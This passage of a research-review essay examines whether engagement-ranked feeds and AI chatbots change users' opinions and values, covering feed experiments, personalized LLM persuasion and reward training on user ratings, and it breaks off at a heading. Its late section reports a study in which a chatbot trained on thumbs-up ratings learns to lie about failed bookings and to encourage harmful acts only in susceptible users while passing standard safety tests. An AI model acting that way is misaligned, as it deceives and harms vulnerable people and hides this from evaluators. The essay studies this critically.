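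With the penalty, the long-horizon system's score, judged by users' initial preferences, rose to 6.21, and engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it is almost 30% relative to the unpenalized system, and few companies would give up that much voluntarily. Relative to ordinary short-sighted training, the drop is only about 8%.

Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not every real setting will have this property. The experiment is therefore evidence that the penalty can work when a system would otherwise manipulate preferences, but not of how often that happens. The researchers also expect real people's preferences to change in more complex ways, which might require much more data to model.

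A company also wouldn't know the true rules, so it would have to rely on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized system entirely inside the learned model, it did almost as well. But the model was too optimistic about the harmful system, estimating that it would score 1.28 by initial preferences when the true score was −0.08. The model still ranked the systems correctly, so it might help a company choose between two feeds even if it understated how much they changed people.

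The random baseline has its own problems. In this simulation the random recommender also moved users, towards the other predictable region, and random recommendations caused drift in the work of Farquhar and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues as well. A penalty based on this baseline therefore accepts whatever changes a random feed would cause. It may also flag harmless changes. Someone who discovers chess through a good recommendation, and would never have come across it in a random feed, counts as a deviation. (Which preferences ought to judge such a change is a moral question.)

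A path-specific objective makes the system indifferent to changes in the user, but a penalty for departing from her initial preferences can give it a new incentive to keep them fixed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system relying on this measure alone would actively try to keep preferences static. If a friend persuaded a woman to become a vegetarian, a feed with this penalty could raise its score by tempting her back with steak recipes.

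## What experiments on real feeds have found

Simulated users acquire new tastes because researchers program them to, so only studies of people can show whether real feeds change anyone. Russell's account of social media combines three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Ranking posts by engagement changes what people see.
2. What people see changes them.
3. The system shows them those posts because changing them raises its score.

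Experiments support the claim that feeds show people angrier posts, at least on Twitter (now X). The evidence that feeds change attitudes is mixed, and the measured effects are modest. A feed could also change attitudes without being rewarded for it, which would be drift. The main experiments did not test whether a system changes people because it is rewarded for doing so.

### What engagement ranking shows people

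*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

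The tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a tweet 0.24 SD above average scores higher than about 59% of the others. Anger increased more, by 0.47 SD across all tweets and 0.75 SD among political ones. The algorithm's choices also made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 SD. But readers answered about single tweets they had just read, and the feelings may not have lasted.

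To test whether hostile tweets rank highly because people want them, Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So, at least for politics, the algorithm increased engagement without showing people more of what they said they wanted.

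Ranking tweets by what people say they want also has a drawback. When the researchers re-sorted each user's tweets this way, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the user's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

X's algorithm still changed what people saw after Elon Musk bought the company. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in the site's chronological feed and the first 100 they would see in its algorithmic "For you" feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

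| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average. Posts from news organizations fell by more than half, which was the largest change and one that a study that measured only political slant would miss.

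In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) labelled the basic human values expressed by posts in the X feeds of 715 American users and compared them with the values the users said they held. They found a mismatch, which they attribute to tensions in what people engage with. These results are evidence about whether a feed fits people's values, but even years of poor fit need not change those values.

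### Switching the algorithm off and on

The best-known test of whether ranking changes people took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to give some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no detectable effect on attitudes.

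These results count strongly against the idea that a ranking algorithm continuously pushes its users towards extremes. If it did, three months without it should have made some difference. But most of the users had probably spent years with the algorithm, and turning it off might not undo its earlier effects.

Gauthier and colleagues could test this because X let users choose their feed, and some participants had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the chronological or algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 (24%) had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared those who switched feeds with those who didn't.

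Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switchers were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The changes seem to have been mainly among Republicans and independents.

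Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, and none of the estimates exceeded 0.04 SD. This group was three times as large as the other, so an equal and opposite effect of 0.12 SD would almost certainly have shown up. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their *affective polarization*, meaning hostility towards the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this asymmetry. Suppose the algorithm shows a woman posts by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts.

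The data fit this account. Participants who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, while those who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. Conservative accounts would also make up a larger share of the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than of people who had never switched, by 9 percentage points, or 60%. The account also fits an earlier finding that people who quit Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, since quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking.

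But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off, so the researchers infer that its effects persist by comparing two groups with different histories. Age, education and other measured traits did not explain the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ in less visible ways, such as a stronger wish for control. The researchers also did not randomize whom people followed, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change in opinion came from the new accounts, and some opinions may last after people stop seeing the posts that produced them.

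### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, so its overall effect doesn't show which posts matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only people's exposure to posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. They recruited American users of X in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model identified such posts. Before the experiment changed the feeds, these posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

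After three days with an unaltered feed, some participants spent a week with the hostile posts moved far down their feeds. Others spent the week with extra hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds and chosen to match their own politics. Each group had a control group with an unaltered feed. Before and after, people rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

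Moving the hostile posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer, and adding more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization, though two degrees is a small change on a 100-degree scale.

A 91% cut in exposure to hostile posts and a 23% rise had about equal effects in opposite directions, so the effects were also not proportional to the change in exposure. People felt less angry and sad while using the calmer feed, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

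The experiment is good evidence that a feed's content can change how people feel about their opponents, at least briefly. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use of X, because the researchers included only people whose feeds contained enough politics. A researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain noted that the experiment took place during the most heated phase of an election, when people are more emotionally sensitive.

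### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers cannot easily change what YouTube recommends to real users, so Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), they report four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

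In the first three experiments, each person watched an assigned video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations shared the political slant of the video just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. People watched for 23 minutes on average. They answered questions about the policy roughly a week before watching and again immediately afterwards, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

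Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but mostly did not change their opinions. In the third experiment, conservatives with slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 points more conservative on the minimum wage than those with balanced ones. Among moderates who started with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05 points. The recommendations had no other statistically significant effects on policy attitudes in these experiments.

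The slanted version changed people's viewing only slightly. Each set of recommendations followed the slant of the previous video, so someone who chose at random would gradually return to an even mix. About 62% of their four choices would match the slant of the first video, compared with 50% in the balanced version. Conservatives' choices shifted by about the same 12 percentage points and liberals' by 6, or about half a video per conservative and a quarter of a video per liberal. A difference this small probably wouldn't change many people's views on gun control.

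The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment to test the popular idea that YouTube leads people down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increasingly extreme sequence had no detectable effect beyond that of the constant one. For moderates, it mattered more whether the videos were liberal or conservative. Liu and colleagues also found little sign of rabbit holes in YouTube's own recommendations, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

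The recommendations were not based on anyone's viewing history or on which videos had persuaded people. The experiments therefore tested the effect of a slanted selection of videos, not the effect of a system that chooses videos according to how each viewer reacts.

### What a null result can show

Liu and colleagues calculate that their first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy score, so the null results rule out large immediate changes in the average viewer. They do not rule out a strong effect on a few susceptible people, because this would barely move the average.

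It also would not rule out a slow effect. Suppose a feed moves its users' opinions by 0.005 SD a week. After seven weeks the total is 0.035 SD, which is too small to distinguish from chance even in the larger of the two groups on X. At the same rate, it would exceed 0.5 SD after two years. But small effects may not accumulate. If hostile posts made people 2 degrees colder every week, people would move across the whole 100-degree scale within a year. People probably get used to such posts, or the effect reaches a limit.

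Most of these experiments change the feeds of a few people and leave everyone else's the same. Suppose writers learn that the algorithm favors angry posts and start writing more of them. A woman who switches to a chronological feed still follows those writers and still reads their angrier posts. If the algorithm has made everyone 5 points angrier by changing what people write and 1 point angrier by changing the order of posts, an experiment that switches only her feed will measure only the 1-point effect. Milli and colleagues point out that the audit of Twitter and the experiments on Facebook and Instagram have this limitation. The studies of television had less of this problem because they compared whole towns or areas, including viewers' neighbors.

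The surveys also mostly measured opinions, which new information can change without changing what a person values. Party identification, measured on X, was probably the closest any of these studies came to measuring a lasting commitment, and it did not change. No experiment measured what kind of life people thought worth living, or followed them long enough to see whether many small changes in taste altered that view.

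The studies also concentrate on politics, although Russell's mechanism would work with any taste that raises clicks. The algorithmic feed on X contained many more entertainment posts, but the researchers did not report whether seven weeks with it made people want more entertainment. Such tastes may well change more easily than opinions about gun control, since most adults have heard those arguments many times.

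### Whether changing people pays

Russell says that deployed algorithms learned to change their users in order to get more clicks. The experiments on real feeds do not establish this, because the researchers changed the posts or swapped one feed for another without changing what a platform's system was trained to maximize. A simpler explanation also fits the results: a system that predicts immediate reactions will put angry or entertaining posts near the top because people react to them, and any change in people's opinions is a side effect.

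The direction of the effect on X also fits Russell's theory poorly. He expects feeds to push people towards whichever extreme makes them more predictable, but X's algorithm moved opinions in one direction, with no detectable effect on partisanship or hostility between parties. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk owned the site.

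Changing what people want also may not raise a feed's score by much. It is hard to do, and the feed can get more clicks immediately by finding more of what they already like.

The reranking experiment gives this doubt some support. Piccardi and colleagues found that changing the number of hostile posts altered people's feelings towards the other party without significantly changing how often they visited, liked posts or reshared them. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. However, people shown extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and a larger study might confirm such a difference. Even if it did, people might reshare hostile posts because they feel provoked, without having changed.

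To test Russell's claim directly, researchers would have to separate changes in preferences from changes in information. They could give groups of people different feeds for several months, then offer everyone the same menu of fully described items. If the groups still chose differently, the feeds would probably have changed what people like. The researchers would also have to check that people whose tastes had changed went on to click more.

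They would then have to find out whether the system chose its posts because of those later clicks. A platform could train two recommenders on the same data, both counting clicks over the following month. One would get credit for all of those clicks. The other would have a path-specific objective, which gives no credit for clicks that result from a change in the user's tastes. If the first recommender showed more of the posts that change people, even when other posts would have gotten more clicks right away, the incentive would be the most likely reason.

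Outside researchers can re-sort a feed with a browser extension, but only the platform can retrain the system behind it. The platform could use its existing A/B tests to keep users on each version for months.

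## What adapting to each listener adds

The argument that AI shapes values in a new way includes the premise that it selects its output separately for each person. This makes its influence stronger only if people differ in which message moves them most. Suppose two messages change Ann's and Ben's opinions by these amounts:

| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 6 points | 2 points | 4 points |
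| Message 2 | 2 points | 6 points | 4 points |

A newspaper that prints one message for both readers moves them by 4 points on average. A system that sends message 1 to Ann and message 2 to Ben moves each of them by 6, so tailoring adds 2 points. But if message 1 moved both of them by 5 points and message 2 moved both by 3, message 1 would be the better choice for both, and tailoring would add nothing.

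If e(i, m) is the effect of message m on person i, the gain from tailoring is:

gain = average over i of [max over m of e(i, m)] − max over m of [average over i of e(i, m)]

In words, this is the average effect when each person gets her own best message, minus the average effect of the single best common message. The difference is zero if the same message is best for everyone, even if some people are easier to persuade than others. For example, if message 1 moved Ann by 8 points and Ben by 2, while message 2 moved Ann by 6 and Ben by 1, message 1 would be best for both.

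The gain from adapting to each listener can't be negative, because a system that can tailor its messages can also send everyone the same one. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point. It is therefore more useful to ask how much personalization helps than whether it can help at all.

A real system also has to guess which message suits whom. If it guesses correctly with probability q in the first example, the average effect is 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q. At q = 0.5 the average is 4 points, the same as printing one message for everyone. If a third message moved both readers by 5 points, choosing between the first two would have a larger average effect than printing the third only if q were above 0.75.

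Before calling a donor, a charity's fundraiser can tailor his pitch to details such as her age and past gifts. During the call he can reply to her objections, and if he calls again next year he can remember what she told him. Chatbots can adapt in all three ways, and researchers have measured how much each one adds.

### Tailoring to a profile

Much of the worry about tailored messages goes back to 2016. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the head of the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica was then promoting its supposed success at swaying voters with messages fitted to their personalities, which the firm inferred from their online behavior. Writing a separate message for each type of person used to take a lot of human labor, but language models can now do it with very little.

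Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested personalized messages in seven sub-studies with 1,788 people. In the first, they asked a language model to write an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and did the same for other traits. The 120 participants rated which ad in each pair was more effective. For each standard deviation (SD) higher that people scored on extraversion, their ratings shifted 0.40 SD towards the extravert's ad. Ads matched to openness and conscientiousness also did better, but ads matched to agreeableness did not.

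A replication with 471 people showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Telling participants that a program had written the ads to suit different personalities made no significant difference. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) also found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of political ads matched to personality (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

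However, the iPhone study compared an ad that fitted a person with one written for the opposite kind of person. In the example of Ann and Ben, this is like comparing 6 points with 2, when the best common message would have scored 4. Participants also rated how effective the ads were, and such ratings are easier to influence than what people believe or buy.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared messages tailored to each reader with messages tailored to the wrong facts and with one good message written for everybody. GPT-4 wrote the tailored messages on four political issues, using up to nine facts about each reader, such as age and party. Averaged over the issues, the tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points, the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12, and the common message by 6.20.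 The effect of the tailored messages did not differ significantly from either of the others, and using more facts did not make them more persuasive.

On support for NATO, whether tailoring seems to help depends on the comparison. Tailored messages moved people by 5.62 points, far more than wrongly tailored ones (0.96 points) but significantly less than the common message (8.37 points).

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is listening. They cite research finding that people of different backgrounds usually respond to political messages in broadly similar ways, which would keep the gain in the formula small. GPT-4 may also have modeled its readers inaccurately, for instance by treating every Democrat as the average Democrat. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree with their critics that this result does not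 rule out effective tailoring by AI, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is often cited as evidence that adapting to each listener can make arguments more persuasive. In the study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms in short online exchanges with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including gender, age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person who didn't have them. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without.

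Without the facts, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform people, but the experiment does not establish that the facts made the difference. The original paper reported a significant gap between GPT-4 with and without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected gain from tailoring is 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the result is compatible with a large gain or with none.

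A much bigger sample narrows the range. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers gave some models personal information in three ways:

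- They put the person's initial opinion and her reasons for it into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information, along with nine further items such as age, ideology and trust in AI.
- They gave the same information to a second model, which chose the most promising of several possible replies.

Tailoring with personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than 1 point. A typical conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring increased the effect by about a twentieth. The table compares this with other changes the researchers studied.

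| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to argue from facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

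The 0.43-point figure does not measure everything that adapting to a person can add, because even a model with no profile could learn during the conversation why someone opposed a policy and respond to her reasons. The profile only gave the other models information about the person from the start.

Better personal data may produce larger gains on topics where the best message varies more from person to person. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed conspiracy theories that participants believed, and reduced their belief by about 21%. Rebutting a theory about the moon landing does little for someone who doubts a vaccine, so people's best messages differ here almost as much as Ann's and Ben's. By contrast, the strongest argument about whether to raise a tax may be much the same for everyone. The 21% is the effect of the whole dialogue, so we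 can't tell from it how much came from the tailoring.

### Replying within a conversation

These experiments come closest to comparing a chatbot with a passive medium when they compare a conversation with a fixed message. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and that the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a smaller study, found no clear advantage for interaction or tailoring over a single generic message. Its messages and conversations mostly shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points.

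Even the larger gain may come from the number of arguments rather than from replying to the listener. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to include many more arguments than a 200-word message. To isolate the effect of replying, researchers could show some participants the messages that a chatbot had written to others. They would then get as much material, but none of it in response to them.

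Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders offer a different check, since people can reply too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. On British policy issues, AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

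AI also wrote longer replies much faster, averaging 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. In a second round, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters and held some of the AI systems to roughly human length and speed. Unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Restricted AI only tied with them, although it could still answer whatever the other person wrote.

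The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation between group averages, but together with the experiment it suggests that AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more material. Plato's Socrates wanted a speaker who knew his listener's soul and when to be brief, but these systems did better with long replies full of factual claims. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

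The persuaders who tried hardest to adapt did not do especially well. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. In the 2025 experiments, the AI was less persuasive when told to draw out people's views before arguing, or to appeal to their moral values, than when simply told to be as persuasive as it could.

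Making many claims may substitute for tailoring. If a chatbot gives Ann and Ben both arguments, and each responds to the one that suits them, both move by 6 points even though the chatbot knows nothing about either. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one possible explanation for the effect of claims. They can't tell from their data whether this is the reason, whether every claim adds a little, or whether people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

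The 2025 experiments also included a system that closely fits the definition of an optimizing system. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted change. This system optimized directly for opinion change, whereas a feed usually optimizes for some kind of engagement.

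This selection added 2.32 points for open-source models and 0.63 for commercial ones. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. But it also increased the number of claims the open-source models made and slightly reduced their accuracy. Some of the gain therefore probably came from choosing replies that would have worked better on anyone. (The predictor learned from past conversations with other people, whereas a model trained on its own users' reactions can learn which of them to treat differently.)

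### Remembering across conversations

A system that remembers its users can adapt to them over weeks or years, which matters more for lasting commitments than winning one argument does. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. The chatbot had no information about the people in one group. For a second group, it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

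Participants rated the informed chatbots as much more personalized, but most of the changes over the five days were about the same in all three groups. Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful and competent, whether or not it had information about them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. However, the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions every day.

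Personalization at first made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. After the first session, willingness was lower than in the control group by 0.35 SD with memory and 0.41 SD with the questionnaire. The memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, so its instructions to personalize may have caused the reluctance. Willingness then rose in every group, and the questionnaire group largely caught up with the control group.

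Memory may have had a slower effect. Transcript counts suggest that disclosures of personal information rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although participants did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If this continued for months, the chatbot would have more and more personal information to use in tailoring its replies. The analysis was exploratory, and five conversations of 15 to 20 minutes give a chatbot far less to remember than a year of daily use would.

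How a chatbot gets its information about a user may matter too. After five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but those in the questionnaire group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that drawing on a questionnaire makes a chatbot seem more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a friend. They did not test this explanation in the trial.

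### How long persuasion lasts

A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, people who had talked with GPT-4o retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs reported in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* lasted at least two months.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their experiments with human experts, and 2,782 of them rated the policy issues again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

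Effects on behavior may not last any longer. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

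These follow-ups measured the effect of whole conversations, so they do not show whether the extra effect of tailoring lasts longer than the rest. They also mostly followed people after one conversation on an issue, while many people use chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound these small effects, and it is similarly uncertain whether the small effects of feeds accumulate. It is also unclear how many people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot without being paid.

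### Values as a means of persuasion

Most of these experiments, like those on feeds, measured opinions about particular issues, which new information can change without changing anyone's values. Since persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, much of the change in opinion may have come from new information and left values unchanged.

Some tailoring depends on values staying the same. In one sub-study, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write appeals for climate action that matched different moral concerns. The loyalty appeal was about protecting one's community and country, and the fairness appeal was about harm to vulnerable people. Each was meant to win support for climate action by connecting it to something the reader already valued. A system could still strengthen that value by appealing to it every day, but a study of people reading one appeal doesn't test this.

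The Google DeepMind trial came closer to measuring values, because Akbulut and colleagues asked what people in general should feel free to do. After five days, participants found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things, though these survey answers may not reflect a lasting commitment. Personalization did not strengthen this change. Compared with the control group, both personalized groups ended up less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots, and the memory group was also less accepting of seeking care from them.

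## Language models trained on users' reactions

Most of the persuasive chatbots in those experiments had instructions to persuade. Developers train ordinary assistants partly on how people react to their replies, which could teach the assistants to influence people without such instructions.

An assistant also has far more possible messages to choose from than a feed does. If a woman has quarreled with her sister, a recommender can at best show her a stranger's video about some other quarrel, while a chatbot can write about her own sister and tell her that she was right to leave the party early. A model that picks each token (a word or word fragment) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the readable ones still vastly outnumber the posts on any platform. Some would probably please her more than anything ever published,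 and training can make the model more likely to write them.

### From ratings to replies

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers from people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

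To turn people's opinions into scores, developers commonly show raters two replies and ask which they prefer, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, explain. They can then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices. In the usual form:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

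Suppose reply A tells the woman she was right, reply B suggests she apologize, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. Their scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The update raises the expected score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by:

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

At β = 0.1 this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to write the two replies equally often would now write the flattering one 98% of the time. Training can thus turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time, though real training may stop well short of this optimum, and other signals may favor the apology.

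### How far ahead the ratings look

Training on users' reactions mostly rewards a reply for its immediate effect on the user. Raters judge a reply as soon as they read it, so the score doesn't depend on what anyone does the following week. If a year of flattering replies made people less willing to apologize, that change would be drift, a side effect that the training didn't reward.

Training on other signals would reward a model for later effects of its replies. A rating at the end of a long conversation partly reflects how the early replies affected the user's mood. Return visits and renewed subscriptions reflect the effects of weeks or months of replies, so training on them would create the long-horizon incentive that some feeds have. A/B tests can also select models by how users behave later. Before a launch, OpenAI uses them to compare versions of a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down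 ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

What a model can learn from ratings also depends on who gives them. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. When the rater is the user, the model has her side of the conversation, and perhaps notes from earlier ones, so it can learn which replies please which kinds of user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out this difference and gives an early demonstration of where it can lead.

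### Learning whom to mislead

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round the model talked to these users, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the results. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behavior in four settings:

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
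|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them |
| Booking | Hearing no bad news about a failed booking | Claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Conversations in which they tried something harmful and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more of them tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree even with extreme opinions |

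The therapy and politics settings rewarded the model for matching what users already wanted or believed. The advice setting is closer to Russell's mechanism, because its users were undecided and the model earned better ratings by changing what they chose. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then made most of the therapy users resistant to such replies. A language model wrote a background for each user, which the chatbot could read. The backgrounds implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

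The chatbot learned to treat users differently without being told to. Harmful encouragement earned good ratings when a user's background contained certain cues and bad ratings when it didn't, so training strengthened it only when those cues were present. This happened even when the backgrounds did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, which suggests that any recognizable difference would be enough. Without personalization, the chatbot would have had to give everyone the same reply, and bad ratings from the other 98% of users would have kept training from favoring the harmful one.

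It also made the problem harder to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better, but in the booking setting, the model trained this way stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them.

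These results came from rewards that covered only the next one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Their experiment is therefore evidence that training on short-term ratings can teach manipulation, but it gives little evidence about the effect of a longer horizon. It also gives little evidence about how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, though Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to teach manipulation.

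### The GPT-4o update

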